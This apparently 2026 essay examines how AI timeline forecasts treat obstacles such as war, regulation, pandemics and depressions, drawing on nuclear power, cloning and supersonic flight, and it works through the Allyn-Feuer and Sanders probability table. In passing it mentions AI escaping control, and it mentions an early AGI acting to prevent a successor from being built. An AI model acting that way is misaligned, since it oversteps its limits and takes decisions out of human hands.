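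Governments also have to want an agreement. Supporters argue that the United States and China share an interest in one, since neither gains by winning a race if its AI then escapes control. This is persuasive only to a government that takes the danger seriously, and Trump's statements suggest that he worries more about losing the race. China's position is less clear, but it already places some restraints on its own companies. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety, and Chinese developers have kept advancing under them.

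The July attack on Hugging Face probably did more than years of argument to get executives talking about slowing down. A worse accident might persuade governments as quickly. Until something does, American policy makes a long, deliberate slowdown unlikely before 2029, unless Congress votes to overrule the president.

### Technologies that people held back

Nuclear power is the best precedent for local and regulatory opposition, which along with high costs held back the American industry for decades. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 increased public opposition and brought stricter rules, but many cancellations came earlier, when costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant and never ran it commercially,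 because local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

The incentives in nuclear power and AI only partly match. Residents near a reactor or a data centre both have reason to object, because they bear the nuisance while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. But a utility that gave up on nuclear power could burn coal or gas and sell the same electricity, while a company that gives up on frontier AI has no equally good substitute to sell. Countries that stopped building reactors also did not fear that a neighbour with more of them would dominate the world. Where governments thought nuclear power was strategically necessary, opponents mostly lost. France, which had little oil or gas, kept building reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them.

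Restraint has been more complete with human reproductive cloning. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people. Nobody has credibly claimed to have done it since, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018 and the US still has no federal ban. Scientists largely supported the restriction because cloning animals often caused deaths and deformities.

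Countries that banned the cloning of children gave up very little. Cloning a child would have no military value and only a small market, and a country that allowed it would gain no advantage over one that did not. In many places, researchers could still make cloned embryos for stem cells, which was more useful. The incentives for AI are the opposite, because customers already pay tens of billions of dollars a quarter and governments expect military benefits. A ban on some narrow use of AI that few people want might hold as well as the cloning bans have, but a ban on the most capable general models would face much stronger pressure.

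In the 1960s the American government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had its own project. Supporters warned that the US would lose its lead in aviation, but Congress rejected this argument and stopped the funding in 1971, after a campaign against the plane's noise, pollution and cost. In 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land. Trump ordered them to lift the ban in 2025.

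The US lost almost nothing by slowing down alone, because supersonic airliners turned out to have little commercial value. Concorde burned so much fuel that only two airlines bought it, and the Soviet aircraft carried passengers for less than a year. American companies went on to sell thousands of slower, cheaper airliners. A country that held back on AI would likewise lose little if the most advanced models proved too expensive for what they could do. But a country that falls behind in AI has more reason to fear that it will not catch up, because AI already does a growing share of AI research, while supersonic aircraft did not help engineers design their successors.

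## How forecasts count these obstacles

Two forecasters who both predict advanced AI in 2032 may treat these obstacles differently. One may assume that no war, crash or ban gets in the way, while the other may have added two years for such events. Some forecasts assume none of the obstacles will occur, others include them without showing how much difference they make, and a few model only the financial ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each obstacle its own probability. Their final estimate now looks far too low, but their calculation is useful for seeing when the obstacles matter.

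### Forecasts that assume nothing goes wrong

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

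The question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would clearly break that assumption. A ban on large training runs probably would too, but a gradual loss of interest among investors might not, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a major disruption. The question also asked about feasibility, not adoption, so it leaves out laws that stop people from using AI that already exists. The year 2047 is therefore a forecast that assumes no major disruption, not a prediction of when respondents actually expected advanced AI. To work out that prediction, a reader would also need to know how likely respondents thought a disruption was.

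The assumption does make changes between surveys easier to interpret. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions match those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier. Because respondents had to set disruption aside both times, they cannot have moved the date simply because they had become less worried about war or regulation.

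Other details of the wording matter even more. The survey's 50% date for when all human occupations would be fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later than the date for the other question, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Adjusting either date by a year or two for a possible recession would give a false impression of precision.

The 2026 forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, use a stricter condition, which is that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. A voluntary pause, such as Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run until January, breaks that condition even though science as a whole carries on. The forecasters also adjust their model's results by judgement, but one adjustment they describe is for a possible shortage of training data, which is a technical obstacle.

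A forecast like this can still be useful. Someone who wants to persuade governments to act needs to say what will happen if they don't, and a forecast that assumed a successful response would hide the danger.

### Forecasts that include obstacles without showing them

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions and earn points for accuracy, forecasters predict when the first general AI system will actually exist, without having to assume that nothing disrupts its development. Anyone who expects a war over Taiwan to delay it should therefore give a later date. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed a forecast of October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

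Nobody can tell how much later forecasters set that date to allow for obstacles. Metaculus also asks about war, and in May 2023 its users gave a 40% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2035. But people who answer the AI question may disagree with that figure or not have seen it. Points also give forecasters little reason to think hard about catastrophes, because points would be of little use after a nuclear war. Metaculus could find out how much forecasters allow for obstacles by asking its AI question again and telling them to assume no war, ban or depression.

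The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived. The remaining 20% covers a permanent ban and the collapse of civilisation as well as technical failure. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts think there is roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (medians of separate answers do not combine exactly), and the date by which they think it more likely than not must be later.

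The institute also uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out both this definition and the condition.

### Forecasts that model only the money

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain. Her estimate of when somebody could afford it rested on a central assumption about spending: the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her median date was around 2050.

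The training cost estimates given earlier suggest that Cotra's figure for 2025 was about right. But she expected the cost to grow by only about 41% a year after that, which now looks too slow. The four biggest spenders already expect to spend more than 2% of American GDP this year, though that covers everything they build, not just one model. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040.

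Her calculation has no separate term for war, sabotage or a ban, and a recession could enter it only as a slower rise in spending. That was reasonable in 2020, when the sums spent on AI were small and few governments had thought about stopping it. But it means that in her forecast, too, only one kind of obstacle makes the dates later than a technical forecast would put them.

AI 2027, published in April 2025, also treats money as the main constraint. In the numerical forecast behind the story, training compute grows 2.35-fold a year after 2028 and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, in each case half the earlier factor. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes 5.5 years. That is slightly longer than the 4.8 years calculated earlier for a case in which spending freezes completely but algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

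One of the scenario's forecasters later called these rates quick guesses that hardly affect the median. This is plausible because a slowdown that begins after 2028 cannot delay something that happens in 2027. Critics argued that if superhuman programming needed another year of growth beyond 2027, companies might run out of money and not reach it until the mid-2030s. The forecasters expected a gentler slowdown, since AI that good would bring in revenue and keep investors interested. So far, Anthropic's revenue in 2026 supports the forecasters' view.

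The title of *AI 2027* also causes confusion. The scenario treats 2027 as roughly the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, not the year by which arrival is more likely than not. The lead author's median was early 2028, and others who worked on the forecasts had medians of 2028 to 2033.

| Forecast | What it says | How it treats the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 that machines can do every task better than humans | Tells respondents to assume no major disruption to science |
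| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Dates for a series of milestones | Assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system in October 2032 | Includes them without showing how much |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI in 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Includes them without showing how much |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI around 2050 | Models a limit on spending only |
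| AI 2027, 2025 | Superhuman coder most likely in 2027 | Halves the growth factors after 2028 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043 | Gives each obstacle a probability |

### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, and had defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpret this definition strictly. The AI must already be at work on a large scale by 2043, cost less than $25 an hour, and have robot bodies for physical jobs.

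The paper lists ten things that must all go right. Each probability assumes that the ones above it have already done so.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| The cost of running AI falls below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
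| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The seventh row covers the possibility that an early, expensive AGI would warn people to stop or act to prevent a successor from being developed. The pandemic figure combines a 95% chance that a natural disease doesn't derail progress with a 95% chance that an engineered one doesn't. The depression figure assumes that a depression happens about once every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance in 20 years, and that half of depressions would delay AI past the date.

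Multiplying the first five rows gives the chance that the technology and the factories are ready:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 ≈ 1.1%

Multiplying the last five gives the chance that nothing derails it:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 38%

Together they give the paper's answer of 0.4%.

Technical and industrial problems lower the result far more than the five social and political dangers do, even though those dangers carry a combined 62% chance of derailment. Removing all five dangers would raise the result only from 0.4% to 1.1%, while removing every technical and industrial problem would raise it to 38%. The 16% figure for running costs alone lowers the result more than all five dangers combined. Even without the five dangers and the first two software factors, the chance would be only 4.4%.

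In the paper's version of the same table for 2100, the technical factors multiply to about 57% and the social ones to about 72%, for a total of 41%. The social factors lower the total less than they do for 2043, because with so much time AI could recover from a war or a ban that lasted decades. But they account for a much larger share of the remaining doubt, because the technical probabilities rise far more.

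### How the paper gets its figure for war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past the deadline. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment by war, and the 70% figure is the chance of avoiding it.

Neither author is an expert on war, so they collected other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the risk stays the same, the chance over 15 years is 36%. In three yearly polls, between 6% and 11% of international relations scholars expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year. Treating their average of 8% as a yearly probability gives 71% over 15 years, which is doubtful because the share of experts who expect an event is not its probability. Forecasts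 of a war between great powers by 2043 went as high as 45%.

The authors leaned towards the lower numbers, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised their estimate because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely, for much the same reason that a state might sabotage a rival's project.

The 75% is harder to check because it depends on how close AI is when the war starts, how many chips developers already have, and how long the factories stay shut. The earlier calculation for a two-year halt in chip supplies found a delay of one to two years, which would push AI past a forecast's deadline only if it was otherwise going to arrive just before then. That timing matches the paper's assumption that transformative AI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the five years before then.

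### Whether the method works

Critics accused the paper of the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. The paper itself discusses an example from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he would have to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth is better than even.

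Businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and it works well enough. But they can measure how many people pass each step, and nobody can do that for transformative AI. The paper defends the method on the grounds that its steps are general enough to cover many routes to AI, and that the same method gives 41% for 2100. The 41% figure shows that the framework can produce a high number, but not that its numbers for 2043 are right.

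The strongest criticism concerns the risk of a war in Taiwan. Each probability should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the fifth step is an enormous increase in chip production. Many of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. In an online discussion, the authors called this "a great criticism" and accepted that they might have relied too much on where factories are today.

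The figure for regulation has a similar problem. Strict regulation would slow research and factory building too, so if both had gone quickly, there probably wouldn't be much regulation. Correcting these errors by raising the war figure from 70% to 85% and the regulation figure from 70% to 90% would lift the final answer only from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

It is also unclear what period the risk estimates cover. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the cases where they do happen, they probably finish just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for a war or a ban to intervene afterwards. The forecasters replied that they meant the chance that an event at any time since 2023 would derail AI development that would otherwise have succeeded. This definition is sensible, but it weakens their reason for raising their estimate of the risk of war. If countries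 go to war because AGI is close, the higher risk applies only to the years when AGI is close. The forecasters answered that AGI would exist for some time before it became cheap enough to be transformative.

A more damaging objection is that the paper counts only surprises that slow AI down. A race between governments might bring in huge sums, an expensive early AGI might make the scientific breakthroughs needed for a cheap one, or an economic boom might increase investment. One critic gave each of these a 5% chance of putting AI back on course for 2043, which makes a 14% chance that at least one does. The calculation then becomes

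0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

The first term covers the 99% of worlds that were not on course, and the second covers the 1% that were. The result is more than 30 times the original estimate. The 5% figures are as much guesswork as anything in the paper, and they may be too high, because a world that was going to miss the deadline by decades would need a very large speed-up to meet it. But even at 1% each, the result would be about 3%. The authors agreed that they had not explicitly allowed for such events and that including them was "very reasonable".

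The paper is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. It makes readers identify the step they disagree with, which a single date from Metaculus does not. But its result is so close to zero that it is extremely sensitive to anything the list leaves out.

### What 2026 has overtaken

Several of the paper's technical assumptions have held up poorly. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if companies still could not make cars drive themselves after 16 years of effort, AI that could do nearly every job must be far away. They added that commercial success this decade would not surprise them. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars.

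They were also too pessimistic about money and chips. They thought a single company might find it "wildly difficult" to raise $100 billion for AI that might not work. In 2026 four companies expect to spend an average of about $180 billion each. They also described 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales as "blistering" and doubted it could last. Those sales were then about $16 billion a year. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, they were $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or about $356 billion a year. At 50% annual growth, sales would not have reached that level until late 2030.

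The 40% estimate for faster learning rested on the idea that AI might need decades of real-world practice, one attempt at a time, as people do. For work on a computer, developers have largely avoided this by training models on existing text and then having them practise on huge numbers of problems at once. These models can now finish programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. Learning from real-world practice is still a serious problem for jobs such as nursing or plumbing, where practice is slow and mistakes can hurt people.

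The lowest figure in the table, 16% for running costs, depends on a comparison with the brain. The paper estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, so matching one person would have cost at least $250,000 an hour on 2023 chips. It acknowledged that AI might need far less computation than a brain, and for programming AI evidently does. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents that cost hundreds of dollars a day. The agents cannot replace the researchers, but they do enough skilled work that an estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour looks like a poor guide to the cost of running AI.

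Other assumptions still hold. According to the paper, manufacturers would have to make about 40 million robots a year for robots to do a large share of physical work, and nobody makes humanoid robots at close to that rate. Nor has anyone shown that AI can do nearly all human jobs without much larger training runs. By the paper's estimate, that training might take at least 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as the largest runs so far. At Nesov's faster rate of growth, developers would reach that amount in a little over seven years.

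These changes make the obstacles more important. Suppose the combined probability of the five technical factors is now 50% instead of 1.1%. With the paper's 38% chance of avoiding derailment, the overall forecast would be 19%. The obstacles would then lower the forecast by 31 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original. However, the 38% applied to a wait of about 20 years, and a shorter wait leaves less time for derailment.

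### Why nearer forecasts are less exposed

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the chance of a severe war over 19 years is 40%, the chance of getting through all 19 years without one is 60%. With a constant hazard rate *h*, that means

(1 − *h*)<sup>19</sup> = 0.60

which gives *h* ≈ 2.7% a year. Over three years the chance of war is 1 − 0.973<sup>3</sup>, or about 8%.

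The table extends the same reasoning to other periods. The third column uses the paper's assumption that 75% of severe wars would delay AI past the date. The last column spreads the risk from all five dangers evenly over the 19 years.

| Years until the forecast date | Chance of severe war | Chance that war derails the forecast | Chance of avoiding all five derailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 6% | 86% |
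| 5 | 13% | 9% | 77% |
| 10 | 24% | 18% | 60% |
| 19 | 40% | 30% | 38% |

Someone who expects AGI in three years can therefore accept all of the paper's estimates of danger and still think there is an 86% chance that nothing derails it. The paper also advises readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to lower its derailment estimates substantially.

The paper expects war and regulation to become more likely as AI improves, so a constant hazard rate is only a starting point. Public opposition in 2026 suggests that it is right about regulation. If the yearly risk of war were three times as high in the last three years before AGI, the chance of war in that period would be about 22% instead of 8%. But some obstacles take time to have an effect. A war that starts six months before a developer finishes its last training run may come too late to stop it, because the developer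 already has the chips.

An event's effect on a forecast depends on how likely the event is and how long a delay it would cause. More events can occur over a long forecast, but there is also more time to recover from each one, so an event has to cause a longer delay to make the forecast wrong.

### Why the median can hide an obstacle

Many forecasts report only a median, the date by which advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived. A small chance of a long delay may barely change that date.

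Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 unless something delays it, and sees a 10% chance of a five-year delay. The mean date moves half a year later (10% of five years). The median stays at 2030, because AGI still has a 90% chance of arriving that year.

Real forecasts are less certain. Suppose instead that, without obstacles, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2029 to the end of 2032. The next table shows how far different chances of a five-year delay move the forecast. The last column refers to the date by which AGI is 95% likely to have arrived.

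| Chance of a five-year delay | Mean moves by | Median moves by | 95% date moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 years | 0.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 60% | 3.0 years | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |

A 10% chance of delay moves the median by less than three months, but it moves the 95% date from late 2032 to the end of 2035. A government that wanted to know how long it might have to prepare would therefore learn almost nothing about the obstacle from the median. Once the delay becomes more likely than not, the median jumps by more than the mean does.

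The effect depends on how uncertain the original forecast was. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time over ten years instead of four, a 10% chance of a five-year delay would move the median by half a year, the same as the mean. So the median is most misleading for confident forecasts of an early date, and less so for more uncertain ones.

Two people can look at the same risk of war and reasonably disagree about whether it matters, because one is thinking about the most likely date and the other about the range of possible dates. The same distinction explains why the AI 2027 forecasters could say that the slowdown they included after 2028 hardly affected the median, while one of them still gave a 10% chance that superhuman programming would not arrive until after 2050.

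### What a forecast should state

For readers to compare a forecast with others, forecasters have to specify what will arrive and whether the date is when the technology becomes possible, when someone builds it, or when most of the economy uses it. They should give probabilities for several dates, including a late one, because unlikely delays barely change the median. They should also date their forecasts, because a calculation from 2023 may be based on assumed chip sales and budgets that companies have since exceeded.

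The forecaster should then list the obstacles that the forecast date doesn't account for. "No disruption" is too vague, because readers will disagree about whether it rules out a recession or a six-month pause. For each obstacle the forecast includes, readers need its probability and the length of the delay it would cause. If the forecast depends on growing budgets, the forecaster should state how much companies are expected to spend each year. The forecaster should also state whether the forecast allows for surprises that would speed up development, such as a race that brings in government money.

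A forecaster could account for these obstacles briefly by giving a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 if companies spend what they plan to and no war, ban, pandemic or depression derails progress, a 77% chance that nothing does, and therefore a 46% chance overall. A reader who thought war half as likely could raise the 77% and recalculate the overall chance.
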